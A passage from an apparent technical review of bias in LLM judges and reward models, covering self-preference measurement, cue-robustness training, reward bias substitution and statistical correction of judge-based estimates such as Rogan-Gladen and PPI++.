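The smaller model is far more biased on the gold-judge measure, but only the larger one is biased on the matched control. The smaller model votes for its own worse answers almost exactly half the time and does the same for other models' worse answers, much as if it were flipping a coin. A judge that did flip a coin, and whose own answers deserved to win 8% of comparisons, would score 42 points on the gold-judge measure (46 for unearned credit minus 4 for unrecognised merit). The larger model scores only 2.1 points because its unearned credit and unrecognised merit largely cancel out.

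Chen, Wang and colleagues suggest that larger models are less biased because they judge better. In the decomposition, larger Qwen models do judge better, but the remainder after the control rises from zero or less for the three smallest models to 11.9 points for the 32-billion-parameter model.

A third approach avoids questions on which the judge did worse. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate answers from 20 models, and kept pairs whose ratings differed by at most 0.25 points out of 10. To show it was competent, a judge first had to pick the higher-rated answer 80% of the time on pairs with a gap of at least 2.5 points. They measure self-preference as the share of closely rated pairs in which the judge picks its own answer whichever order the two answers appear in, minus the rate at which it picks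 an arbitrarily designated answer when neither is its own.

Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others and three scored close to zero. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs, against a baseline of 43.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked its own in 19.3%, against 42.2%. A score near zero doesn't always mean that a judge is impartial. Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.7% on both rates because it almost never picked the same answer after a swap. The competence check is needed to catch judges like this, whose choices follow position.

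"Equal" in this design means equal according to GPT-5 and Gemini, whose ratings had a rank correlation of only 0.66. If both underrate something that LongCat's answers do well, LongCat will appear to favor its own answers when it correctly credits that strength. The baseline can't detect this because it shows how LongCat treats other models' answers, not how other judges treat LongCat's.

Designs that hold the answer fixed and change the judge fill that gap. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares the rank a judge gives its own answer to a medical question with the rank outside judges give the same answer. Every judge ranked itself higher than the outside judges did, but two other measures of self-preference gave different results for the same judges. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) tests for favouritism within model families by subtracting both the human rating and the average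 bias of judges from outside the family, and finds no effect above 0.035 standard deviations. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026), which also pairs different author models with different judges, does not detect higher scores for a model's own text.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the metrics measure different things. To rank models, evaluators need the net bias, since unearned credit and unrecognised merit both change the totals. To explain why a judge approved its own wrong answer, they need the matched comparison on wrong answers, ideally with outside judges evaluating the same pairs.

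### Familiar wording and shared beliefs

Even a clean remainder doesn't show that the judge recognises its own work. Wataoka and colleagues propose that judges favour familiar text. They measure familiarity by perplexity, which is lower the more predictable a model finds a text, and a model's own text tends to have low perplexity. Five of the six models they could test chose low-perplexity answers more often, and four did so more strongly than people. When they compared answers with similar perplexity, four of the six treated their own text and other models' text about the same. (GPT-4, which had shown the largest bias, was not among them because its perplexities were unavailable.)

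If that is right, self-preference is a distortion, but one triggered by how predictable the text is to the judge rather than by who wrote it. However, an answer can have high perplexity either because it is written oddly or because it states a fact the judge hasn't learned. Wataoka and colleagues suggest that such texts may come from fields where the judge's understanding is incomplete. Matching answers on perplexity may therefore remove some of the effect of the judge's ignorance along with the effect of style.

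Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tried to separate the effects of wording and belief. Their judges compared answers to multiple-choice questions about long texts. Replacing two words of a judge's own answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to prefer that answer when it was wrong. Mistral-Small-24B's accuracy on such pairs, for instance, rose from 26.8% to 33.5%. The same edits had much less effect when other models judged, and human raters saw no difference in quality, so wording seems to affect a judge's preference for its own answers.

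Mahbub and Feng next had the judge paraphrase the competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. If style were the only cause, self-preference should have disappeared, but it increased. They suggest that once the style is the same, the judge picks the answer it agrees with. Under the definitions used here, that is a capability failure, because the judge misread the passage when it answered and misreads it again when it grades. The paraphrasing may have added to the effect, since a judge that misunderstands a passage could easily garble a correct argument about it.

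In a last experiment, the judge's wording and its belief about the answer favored opposite choices. The judge wrote the reasons for the competitor's correct choice, and the competitor wrote the reasons for the judge's wrong one. The three stronger judges became more willing to pick the correct choice when they had written the reasons for it, so wording could outweigh belief. But stronger models may also write better reasons, which would partly justify the preference.

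The cleanest way to isolate the effect of authorship is to keep the text fixed and change only the author label. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that telling a judge a text is its own, or another model's, shifts the score. Because the text is identical, neither familiarity nor ignorance can explain a difference in scores between the two labels. But this method measures how a judge responds to being told who the author is, and most judges are not given that information.

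### Crossing the cue with a reference answer

The matched control works for self-preference because other models supply wrong answers for free. For cues in general, a tester can vary the judge's knowledge directly by supplying a correct reference answer, and check whether the cue still works. This takes four versions of each item:

1. no citation and no reference answer
2. a citation but no reference answer
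3. a reference answer but no citation
4. both

Everything else stays the same, and each version gets its own calls. Suppose the judge grades wrong answers one at a time, and the numbers show how many it approves:

| Condition | Without citation | With citation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reference answer | 50% | 70% | 20 points |
| Reference answer, judge A | 2% | 5% | 3 points |
| Reference answer, judge B | 2% | 20% | 18 points |

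The following interpretation is a proposal, not an established test. Most of the citation's effect on judge A came from the judge's inability to tell that the answers were wrong. Judge B's distortion does not depend on ignorance, since the judge still approves one in five wrong answers with a citation attached even when it is given the correct answer. A result in between, such as 10 points, would suggest that both causes contribute.

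Judge A still favors citations when it has the reference, however. Without the reference, a citation raises the odds of approval from 1 to 2.3. With it, the odds rise from 0.020 to 0.053, which is a factor of 2.6. The bias is about as strong as before, but it changes fewer verdicts because the judge is now nearly certain. The same thing happened to the judge that used citations as legitimate evidence when it knew nothing else. The 20-point effect will probably return on the next set of questions that A can't answer. The tester should therefore report the effect in percentage points, to show how much it changes the verdicts, and as an odds ratio or a shift in the threshold c, to show how strong it is.

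This interpretation needs three checks. First, the reference has to improve verdicts when there is no citation. Otherwise the judge may be ignoring or overruling the reference, and an effect that stays at 18 points is uninformative. Second, a reference taken from an unrelated question should leave the effect near 20 points. If it doesn't, the extra text alone was weakening the citation's effect. Third, as in any test of a cue, the citation should also be added to correct answers.

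The method suits questions with one correct answer. When many answers are acceptable, as with Kumar and colleagues' news summaries, it is better to supply source material. The method also needs a fair number of items because it compares two differences. The fall from 20 points to 3 would have a margin of error of roughly 14 points with 100 wrong answers in each condition, and about 7 with 400, ignoring the precision gained by reusing the same items.

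The same design can test self-preference. The tester compares how the judge rates its own wrong answers and other models' wrong answers, with and without the correct answer in the prompt. If Qwen2.5-72B's 20-point self-preference on MATH500 disappeared when the correct answer was included, the most likely explanation would be that it makes the same mistakes when judging as when answering. Krumdick and colleagues found that self-written references increase self-preference, but this doesn't show which cause is responsible, because such a reference can contain the same mistake as the answer.

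Some existing experiments cross a cue with better evidence instead of a reference answer. In the restaurant test by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, the misleading account still swayed three models once the reviews had labels. Brown and colleagues let judges check the work with tools, but the false expert note still overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. In one case, the judge confirmed that all 200 customer records had reached the database, then wrote "I defer to the expert's judgment" and marked the task as failed.

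Brown and colleagues had a panel of three models classify the overturned verdicts. The panel found that the judge had reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it in 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's overturned verdicts and 75% of Claude Opus 4.7's. These cases resemble judge B. The two open-weight judges more often stopped checking too early or invented evidence, and the note swayed them less when they investigated for longer, as expected of judge A. For the Claude models, longer investigations were associated with more overturned verdicts. But the judges chose how long to investigate and may have spent longer on harder tasks, so neither trend shows what effect more evidence would have. Testing that effect would require a condition in which the judges had no tools.

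## Choosing a fix that matches the diagnosis

Each fix acts on one cause of error and leaves the others in place. It usually makes sense to supply missing evidence and knowledge first, then remeasure the cue's effect, because a cue changes fewer verdicts when the judge can tell which answer is right.

| Diagnosis | Fix | What the fix leaves untouched |
|---|---|---|
| Missing evidence | Give the judge the source, file or program output | Trouble using the evidence, and any cue that sways the judge |
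| Missing knowledge or weak reasoning | A reference answer, tools, more time to reason, or a stronger model | The response to cues, which can return on questions without a reference |
| Preference for a position | Judge each pair in both orders and keep only verdicts that agree | Pairs on which the order decides, which end up without a winner |
| Response to an author label or a claim in the prompt | Remove the label or claim | A taste for familiar wording, and mistakes that the judge shares with the author |
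| Response to a cue in the answer's text | Train on data in which the cue doesn't predict the label, or change the training objective | Lack of knowledge, and cues that the training didn't cover |
| Random error | Make several calls and take the majority | Every error that recurs |

### Fixes that need no training

A stronger model is the most general fix for a capability failure, but it helps less reliably with distortions. Zhou and colleagues gave Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters the same training. Accuracy rose with size for both judges and reward models. The flip rate fell with size for judges but was low at every size for reward models. All of these models had received training against cues, so models without that training may behave differently. Roytburg and colleagues found that self-preference grew with size in Qwen2.5 models on open-ended requests.

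Tools and references supply facts, but a judge can still disregard them. For example, the judge that confirmed all 200 database records then deferred to a false expert note.

Judging each pair in both orders cancels a preference for a position, but it doesn't help the judge tell which answer is better. The small Llama model that picked the same position in both orders for 58 of 60 pairs would produce almost all ties. Removing an author label stops the judge from reacting to the label, but the judge can still prefer wording like its own.

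Repeated calls reduce only chance variation, so they barely helped the smallest Qwen3 judge, which repeated nearly all of its errors. They do almost nothing for a reward model, because it computes nearly the same score each time.

Telling a judge to ignore cues is easy, but the instruction can lower accuracy more than the cue does. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had models choose between a right and a wrong answer to exam questions. Qwen3-4B got 66.2% of 246 validation questions right, and 63.3% when the prompt claimed that most people chose the wrong answer. With debiasing instructions from earlier work, it got 40.9% right when there was no cue. Guessing would give 50%, so many of its replies probably contained no usable choice.

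### Training a judge against cues

Zhou and colleagues developed a training method that uses the same list of cues as JudgeBiasBench. They start with ordinary pairs of a better and a worse answer. For cues in an answer's text, GPT-4o writes an additional answer that is plausible but subtly wrong and prominently displays the cue. For cues in the prompt or the order, they alter the comparison as they do in the test. GPT-4o then checks whether the better answer is still better, which removes 11.9% of the new items. Two annotators checked 100 of the remaining answers with cues in their text. The original order of quality held for 96, but the cue was present in only 87.

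A judge trains on this data in two stages. It first imitates GPT-4o's written reasoning on 100 examples per cue. Then, during reinforcement learning, it writes four verdicts on each item. A correct verdict earns one point, and a badly formatted one loses half a point. The training makes verdicts that score above the average of the four more likely and those below it less likely.

The main control went through both stages without any of the cue items. On the four general benchmarks in the last columns, a verdict counts as correct only if the judge picks the better answer in both orders.

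| Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy without cue | Accuracy with cue | Flip rate | RewardBench | JudgeBench | RMB | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 71.8% | 61.4% | 26.9% | 68.3% | 37.1% | 59.3% | 45.8% |
| Trained without cue items | 73.1% | 64.9% | 20.7% | 80.4% | 53.4% | 61.6% | 61.8% |
| Trained with cue items | 72.1% | 77.4% | 10.8% | 79.7% | 49.7% | 60.7% | 59.3% |

The full training cut the flip rate by 16 points but raised accuracy on the original pairs by only 0.3 points, which is good evidence that distortion and ability can change separately. The control shows that ordinary training accounts for about 6 of the 16 points and the cue items for the other 10. Most of the reduction came from reinforcement learning, which lowered the flip rate to 12.7% by itself, while imitation alone left it at 26.4%.

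The cue items also slightly lowered scores on all four general benchmarks, by 0.7 to 3.7 points relative to the control. The drop grew with the share of cue items. When there were as many cue items as ordinary pairs, agreement on RMB fell to 53.2%, and the flip rate was no lower (11.9%).

Accuracy on the original pairs may have stayed steady because two changes cancelled out. In 1,000 of the 4,504 original pairs, the better answer always comes first. The untrained judge got about 87% of these right, but only 63.2% in the majority-opinion set, so many of its correct choices probably came from a preference for the first answer. Training that removed this preference would lower accuracy on those 1,000 pairs, and the judge would have had to improve on others to keep the total steady. Less position bias would also raise scores on the general benchmarks, because they require the same choice in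 both orders.

### Contrastive training for reward models

A reward model writes no verdicts, so Zhou and colleagues train its scores directly. Let s⁺ be the score of the better answer, s⁻ that of the ordinary worse answer, and s̃ᵢ the scores of the wrong answers with cues. The model learns to minimise

loss = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + exp(s⁻/τ) + Σ exp(s̃ᵢ/τ)) ]

The fraction is close to 1, and the loss close to 0, when the better answer scores well above all the others. The constant τ, here 0.5, controls how much a given difference in scores affects the loss. Suppose the better answer scores 2, the ordinary worse one scores 1, and a wrong answer with a made-up citation also scores 2. The loss is then 0.76. If the model learns to give the answer with the made-up citation a 1, the loss drops to 0.24.

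For a reward model based on Qwen2.5-7B, this method gave a flip rate of 12.2%, compared with 33.3% for a model trained on ordinary pairs with a standard loss. Most of the improvement came from the data, since adding cue items under the standard loss reduced the rate to 14.4%, while the new loss without them reduced it only to 30.4%. Accuracy on the original pairs was 75.5% with the full method and 77.0% with the standard one.

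### When accuracy rises with the cue

After training, the judge was right more often with the cue (77.4%) than without it (72.1%). The same was true of the reward model based on Qwen (80.5% with the cue, 75.5% without) and one based on Llama (83.7% with, 77.2% without). If a judge ignored the cue and the edits changed nothing else, its accuracy should stay about the same.

Zhou and colleagues treat the high accuracy with the cue as robustness, but the judge could also have learned to penalise the cue. In 86% of the test items, the cue favours the worse answer, so a judge that marks down citations, headings and popular choices would do well without assessing the answers any better. Training would encourage this, because the cue usually comes with a wrong answer in the training data too. For instance, lowering the score of a cited answer always reduces the contrastive loss, because the cited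 answer in that loss is never the right one.

The published rates imply that the trained judge corrected nearly half of its original errors once the cue was added, compared with about a third before training. The two trained reward models corrected about 60% of theirs.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's filtering of the edited pairs is another possible explanation. It favoured edits that made the better answer easier to recognise, so even a judge that ignored the cue might do better on the edited pairs. The 18 overseers in the main test saw the same filtered items and none did better with the cue, but all were still susceptible to cues, which could have hidden a gain from easier items. A learned penalty and the filter may both have contributed.

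The crossed design could separate the two explanations, because moving the cue to the better answer should make a judge that penalises the cue less accurate. The gender and race sets already do something similar, since the identity statement appears in the wrong answer during training but in the better one during the test. A judge that had learned to penalise such statements should do badly on these two sets. The results for the trained judges pool all the cues, so they don't show whether this happened.

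The judge with the lowest flip rate may therefore not be the best one. In one variant, Zhou and colleagues doubled the share of cue items. This variant had a higher flip rate than the main version (15.1% versus 10.8%), but its accuracy was nearly the same without the cue (76.0%) as with it (76.2%), which is closer to what indifference to the cue would look like.

### Over-correction and balanced data

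Comparing a reward model's choices with human preferences is a more direct check for over-correction. Bharadwaj and colleagues took training pairs in which neither answer had a certain feature, such as jargon or a list, and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer. They then trained their reward models further on the new pairs and some ordinary ones. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length.

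For lists, however, disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3%, and for sycophancy from 40.6% to 44.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to over-correction. The reward models had favored lists about as much as people did, and sycophancy somewhat less, so there was no excess for the training to remove. The human votes on sycophancy were too divided to support much of a conclusion, but the result for lists clearly shows why a tester should first establish that a judge favors a feature too much. The training should then stop when the judge's preference matches the standard.

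A training set can avoid teaching a model that a cue means "wrong" by attaching the cue equally often to right and wrong answers. Wang and colleagues do this with claims such as "90% of people choose X", so the claims carry no information. The model earns one point for a correct answer, plus γ₁ if the claim was false. It loses γ₁ if it follows a false claim, and γ₂ if it answers incorrectly when the claim was true.

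They argue that the best strategy is then to ignore the claim, but this depends on the size of the bonus and the penalties. Suppose a model has no idea which of two answers is right. Its expected reward is

following the claim: ½ × 1 − ½ × γ₁

opposing the claim: ½ × (1 + γ₁) − ½ × γ₂

Opposing the claim yields a higher reward than following it whenever γ₂ is less than twice γ₁. If both are 0.5, for example, following the claim yields 0.25 and opposing it yields 0.5. The balanced data removes one incentive to oppose the cue, but the reward can reintroduce that incentive.

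The results are encouraging but harder to interpret than they look. On 432 test questions from subjects outside the training data, Qwen3-4B's accuracy against a false majority claim rose from 70.1% to 83.3%. On the validation questions, the figures make it possible to separate ability (d′) from the pull of the cue (c, which is negative for a lean towards the answer that the cue favours):

| Cue and model | Cue favours right answer | Cue favours wrong answer | d′ | c |
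|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority claim, before training | 71.3% | 63.3% | 0.64 | −0.11 |
| Majority claim, after training | 78.3% | 68.7% | 0.90 | −0.15 |
| Irrelevant information, before training | 78.8% | 45.9% | 0.49 | −0.45 |
| Irrelevant information, after training | 81.7% | 73.9% | 1.09 | −0.13 |

Accuracy without any cue also rose, from 66.2% to 80.8%. The model leaned towards the majority claim, the only cue in the training data, about as much as before, but it had leaned little to begin with, and 246 questions are too few to detect a small change. Its lean towards irrelevant information, which the training never included, shrank a lot. So the method seems to have improved both the model's ability and its resistance to some cues, though not all.

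### Teaching quality and indifference together

Crome, a method from Srivastava and colleagues, doesn't need a list of cues. It uses a language model to help build two kinds of pairs, then adds them to a reward model's training data.

One kind of pair teaches the reward model to respond to quality. The language model names the attributes that matter for a question, such as factuality or relevance, and rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse. The reward model learns to prefer the better version. An irrelevant feature, such as length, may change along with the attribute, so these pairs alone could still teach the reward model to rely on that feature.

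The other kind teaches the reward model to ignore differences that are irrelevant to the question. Crome pairs two answers with an unrelated question. An accurate and an inaccurate explanation of photosynthesis are equally useless to someone who asks how to change a tyre, so the correct label is a tie. Any difference in their scores must come from something irrelevant, such as length or tone.

Let Δ be the difference between the two scores, and σ the function that turns it into a probability of preferring the first answer. The loss for each kind of pair is

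quality pair: −log σ(Δ)

tie pair: −½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

The first loss keeps falling as the better answer's score rises further above the other's. The second is lowest, at 0.69, when the two scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2 in either direction. It therefore discourages penalizing long answers as much as rewarding them, unlike training that shows the cue only on wrong answers.

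Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also uses answers to other questions. A pairwise model built on Gemma-2-9B averaged 81.2% accuracy on RewardBench with ordinary training, 82.5% with RRM and 87.8% with Crome. The largest gains over RRM were in safety (from 74.7% to 87.1%) and reasoning (from 87.3% to 94.4%).

They also tested the models on reWordBench, which applies 23 kinds of change that should not affect the verdict, such as paraphrases and irrelevant code. Crome outperformed the other two methods on 21 of them. But Crome's accuracy fell by 19.8% relative to RewardBench, and RRM's fell by 21.5%, so Crome already had most of its lead on the ordinary items. Crome seems to have improved the ability to recognise quality more than the ability to ignore irrelevant cues.

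Some of that ability may come from the language model that writes the pairs. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote them in the main experiment. When the open model Gemma-3-27B wrote them instead, Crome's lead over RRM on RewardBench shrank from 5.3 points to 2.6.

The tie pairs help, since every version that included them was more accurate and more robust than a version with quality pairs alone. However, in four of seven comparisons, Crome scored 1.0 to 3.3 points lower than RRM on Chat-Hard, the difficult conversational part of RewardBench.

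### When one distortion replaces another

Removing a cue's influence from a reward model doesn't guarantee that a system trained on its scores will improve. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, describe cases in which training pressure moves from the corrected feature to another one. They trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, with scores from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama and subtracted a penalty for length:

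reward = score − λ × (number of tokens / 100)

The λ values were 0, 4 and 8, with four training runs for each. At λ = 8, 100 extra tokens lowered the score by 8 points. This is a heavy penalty, because the same reward model's scores for the better and worse answers in JudgeBiasBench differed by 9.15 points on average.

| | No penalty | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
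| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on open factual questions (TriviaQA) | 56% | 41% |

The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and much less factually accurate. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, and sycophancy didn't change significantly. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or factual accuracy, so the penalty caused both problems.

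The claim that the pressure "moved" to confidence is less certain. Hedges take up words, so a model that has to be brief may drop them first and sound more confident as a side effect. Brevity may also have hurt factual accuracy directly. Either way, the result is just as bad for someone who wants a better model.

A test on a fixed set of answers can miss this kind of harm, and Lamparth and colleagues prove that it sometimes must. Their proof uses an artificial reward model that adds up three features with equal weight. We can call them length, confidence and real quality. The features are uncorrelated in the test set. Someone then removes length from the score. In the system trained on the new score, the other two change by

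change in confidence = −r(length, confidence) / β

change in quality = −r(length, quality) / β

Here r is the correlation between two features in the answers that the system wrote before this training, and β is how strongly the training holds the system to its old behaviour. Removing the reward for length lowers quality if the longer answers tended to be better, and raises it if they tended to be worse. The same correction can therefore help one system and harm another even though its test set results are identical, and even perfect labels for that set wouldn't reveal the difference.

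Real replies do contain such correlations. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies by eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that sided with the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophantic replies to questions like these, even though sycophancy didn't rise in the training experiment.

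A survey of 30 published attempts to remove biases by changing reward models or preference training found none that reported enough to show it had removed a bias without shifting it or over-correcting. Twelve showed that the resulting system improved, but not whether other irrelevant features had changed.

A tester can check for this by using the corrected and uncorrected reward models to choose among many answers, or in short training runs, and comparing the results. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two different starting systems and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. The comparison covers only the features that someone thought to measure.

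### Does step-by-step reasoning reduce distortion?

When a judge can solve a task but doesn't do so while grading, an obvious fix is to have it reason before giving a verdict. The evidence that this also reduces distortion is mixed. In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025), small Qwen3 judges were more accurate with extended reasoning than without it, and their verdicts were more consistent in a test of verbosity bias (83.5% against 73.9%). But the higher consistency may not mean less bias, because a judge that is more confident in the right answer will change fewer verdicts even if its preference for long answers is just as strong.

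Zhou and colleagues also conclude that reasoning helps, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini had low flip rates, between 10.2% and 12.3%. But Kimi K2, which doesn't use extended reasoning, had a rate of 12.4%, so the comparison only weakly supports that conclusion. Their training experiments are more informative because they start from the same model. When the first stage taught Qwen2.5-7B to give only a verdict, its final flip rate was 14.3%. When it taught the model to imitate written reasoning, the rate was 10.8% with GPT-4o as the teacher, 12.1% with DeepSeek-R1 and 14.1% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the benefit ranged from 0.2 to 3.5 points.

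Reasoning models are still susceptible to cues. In an example from Wang and colleagues, OpenAI's o1 correctly said that the Great Wall of China is not visible from space, then reversed its answer when the prompt claimed that most people disagreed. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) cites research suggesting that long chains of reasoning create more openings for attacks. But reasoning models as a group don't seem especially vulnerable to the JudgeBiasBench cue that imitates such reasoning ("wait, wait, wait..."). It reversed 11.4% of DeepSeek-R1's correct verdicts and 8.5% of o4-mini's, compared with 11.9% of Claude's and 8.7% of Kimi K2's.

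Step-by-step reasoning sometimes increases self-preference. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated their matched comparison with judges that reasoned this way, self-preference fell in some cases but rose for the Qwen models and in most of the general-knowledge results. Reasoning may lead the judge back to its earlier mistake. If so, the remedy is a correct reference answer or a better-informed judge.

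A tester can find out how reasoning affects a particular judge by running the crossed design with and without reasoning. If d′ rises but c stays the same, reasoning has made the judge more capable but no less biased, and the cue will probably still sway it on harder questions.

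## Correcting scores when the judge stays as it is

Sometimes a team can't retrain or replace a judge, for instance because another company runs it. If the team only wants to know what share of a system's answers is good, it can have people label a small sample and use those labels to correct the judge's estimate. The correction doesn't show which verdicts are wrong, so it can't help pick the best answer or improve a training reward.

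Suppose the judge approves or rejects answers one at a time. Let θ be the share of answers that really are good, q₁ the share of good answers that the judge approves, and q₀ the share of bad answers that it rejects. Its overall approval rate p combines the good answers it rightly approves and the bad ones it wrongly approves:

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives the correction:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

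Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges. In one of the paper's examples, the judge has q₁ = .9 and q₀ = .7. If half of a system's answers are good, this judge approves 60%, and the formula corrects that to (.6 + .7 − 1)/.6 = 50%. Without the correction, the judge overrates any system with fewer than 75% good answers and underrates any with more.

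The denominator, known as Youden's J, is the approval rate for good answers minus the approval rate for bad ones. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. Because the formula divides by J, a small J magnifies every error in the estimates of p, q₁ and q₀.

### When the correction beats the human labels alone

A team with 200 human labels could simply report the share of those answers that people approved. The correction is worth the trouble only if it is more precise. Its variance is approximately

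[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)²q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ²q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / J²

where n is the number of answers the judge assesses, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of bad and good answers that people label. More verdicts shrink only the first term, so they can't make up for a shortage of labels.

Lee and colleagues work out when the correction has the lower variance, assuming unlimited verdicts from the judge. If q₁ and q₀ are equal, both must be above about .854. Even when both are .9, the share of good answers must be between 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, another 2026 paper, reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences on 68.34% of chatbot comparisons. If its errors were balanced,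 q₁ and q₀ would both be about .68, far below the threshold of about .854.

The formula does badly here partly because it wastes information. It uses the labels to learn the judge's error rates but ignores how many of the labelled answers people approved. A method called PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference, starts from that share instead:

estimate = share people approved + λ × (judge's approval rate on the other answers − its approval rate on the labelled ones)

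If the judge approves a smaller share of the labelled answers than of the unlabelled ones, the labelled sample is probably worse than average, so the estimate moves up. For a judge with a low J, the weight λ is close to 0 and the method relies almost entirely on the human labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that even the simple version with λ = 1 has a lower variance than the formula in large samples, if the labelled answers are a random sample of those under evaluation.

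For a system with 60% good answers, 200 random labels and unlimited verdicts, the 95% margins of error are:

| Judge | Human labels alone | Formula | PPI++ with the best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₁ = .9, q₀ = .8 | ±6.8 points | ±6.8 points | ±4.8 points |
| q₁ = .9, q₀ = .5 | ±6.8 points | ±13.6 points | ±6.1 points |

With the weaker judge, the formula doubles the uncertainty. But it still works when the labelled set contains a different share of good answers than the set being scored. Suppose the team labels equal numbers of good and bad answers to study the first judge's errors. Using the human labels alone would then give an estimate of 50% for the system's share of good answers, and prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 would give 57%. The formula gives the correct 60%, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both sets.

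### Shared and separate calibration

Estimating q₁ and q₀ from labelled answers is called calibration. Calibrating a judge once and reusing the rates for every new model requires no human labels for the new models, but whether this works depends on why the judge errs.

Suppose a plain model and a verbose model are each right 60% of the time. The judge approves 90% of the right answers from both. It rejects 80% of the plain model's wrong answers but only 50% of the verbose model's, because length makes wrong answers look better.

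| | Plain model | Verbose model |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 60% | 60% |
| Judge's approval rate | 62% | 74% |
| Corrected with the plain model's rates | 60% | 77% |
| Corrected with each model's own rates | 60% | 60% |

Shared calibration turns a false lead of 12 points into one of 17. This follows from the formula. When two models share the same rates, q₀ cancels out of the difference between them, which leaves

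corrected lead = difference in approval rates / J

The correction therefore divides the raw lead by 0.7. As long as J is positive, shared calibration cannot reverse a wrong ranking and always makes the gap look larger.

Models can share one calibration if the judge makes errors at the same rate for all of them, as when it is equally strict with everyone. They can't share one if the errors are tied to a cue that some models show more than others. Shared calibration can also fail without any distortion, when one model's questions are harder or its mistakes are subtler. For example, a judge might reject $115 for the books more often than the near miss of $295. Its q₀ would then be lower for a model whose mistakes are mostly near misses.

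Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly this can go with real models. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered multiple-choice exam questions with known answers. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read the reasoning without the final answer letter and decided whether it led to the correct answer. For shared calibration, Fiedler used the rates from Qwen's answers for both models. These are the estimates of Gemma 3's lead over Qwen, in percentage points:

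| Subject and judge | True lead | Raw verdicts | Shared rates | Separate rates | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Mistral Large | 0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −3.7 | −0.7 |
| Mathematics, Gemma 4 | 0.3 | −3.8 | −5.7 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | −0.2 | 14.2 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 4.8 | −11.5 | −21.8 | −6.6 | 13.3 |

In biology, Gemma 3 was the better model, but shared calibration put it far behind. With Mistral Large as the judge, the 95% interval ran from −49.3 to −19.4, so the result looked conclusive. Separate rates avoided the false certainty, but the interval then ran from −63.5 to 52.8, because J was only .09 for Gemma 3's answers. (The last two columns also needed twice as many labels as the shared rates.)

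PPI++ got the direction right but overstated the lead, and its intervals excluded the true value. Fiedler links this to the judges' poor quality. An unlucky sample seems at least as likely an explanation, because all the estimates come from one random split of the questions and PPI++ relies mostly on the human labels when J is low.

Most of the difference in biology came from right answers that the judges rejected. Mistral Large approved 98.8% of Qwen's right answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's. The other judge also approved 74.6% of Gemma 3's, which suggests the cause lies in those answers. Perhaps their reasoning often didn't state the final choice, in which case the judges rejected them for lack of evidence and not because of a cue.

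### Checking whether a calibration carries over

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between the two, with confidence intervals. This check gave a clear warning in biology but not in mathematics. In mathematics, the intervals for the difference included zero, yet shared calibration still produced a significant lead for Qwen when the models were practically tied.

The difference in J also fails to detect cues that shift the judge's threshold. Suppose a plain model has a q₁ and q₀ of .8, while a verbose model has a q₁ of .9 and a q₀ of .7, so J is .6 for both. If each model is right 60% of the time, the judge approves 56% of the plain model's answers and 66% of the verbose model's, and shared calibration again produces a false lead of 17 points. Something similar may have happened on Fiedler's engineering questions. Mistral Large rejected 79.6% of Qwen's wrong answers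 but 63.7% of Gemma 3's, and approved slightly more of Gemma 3's right ones. The interval for the difference in J included zero, but shared calibration gave Gemma 3 a lead of 20.8 points instead of the true 1.2. Comparing q₁ and q₀ separately is therefore safer.

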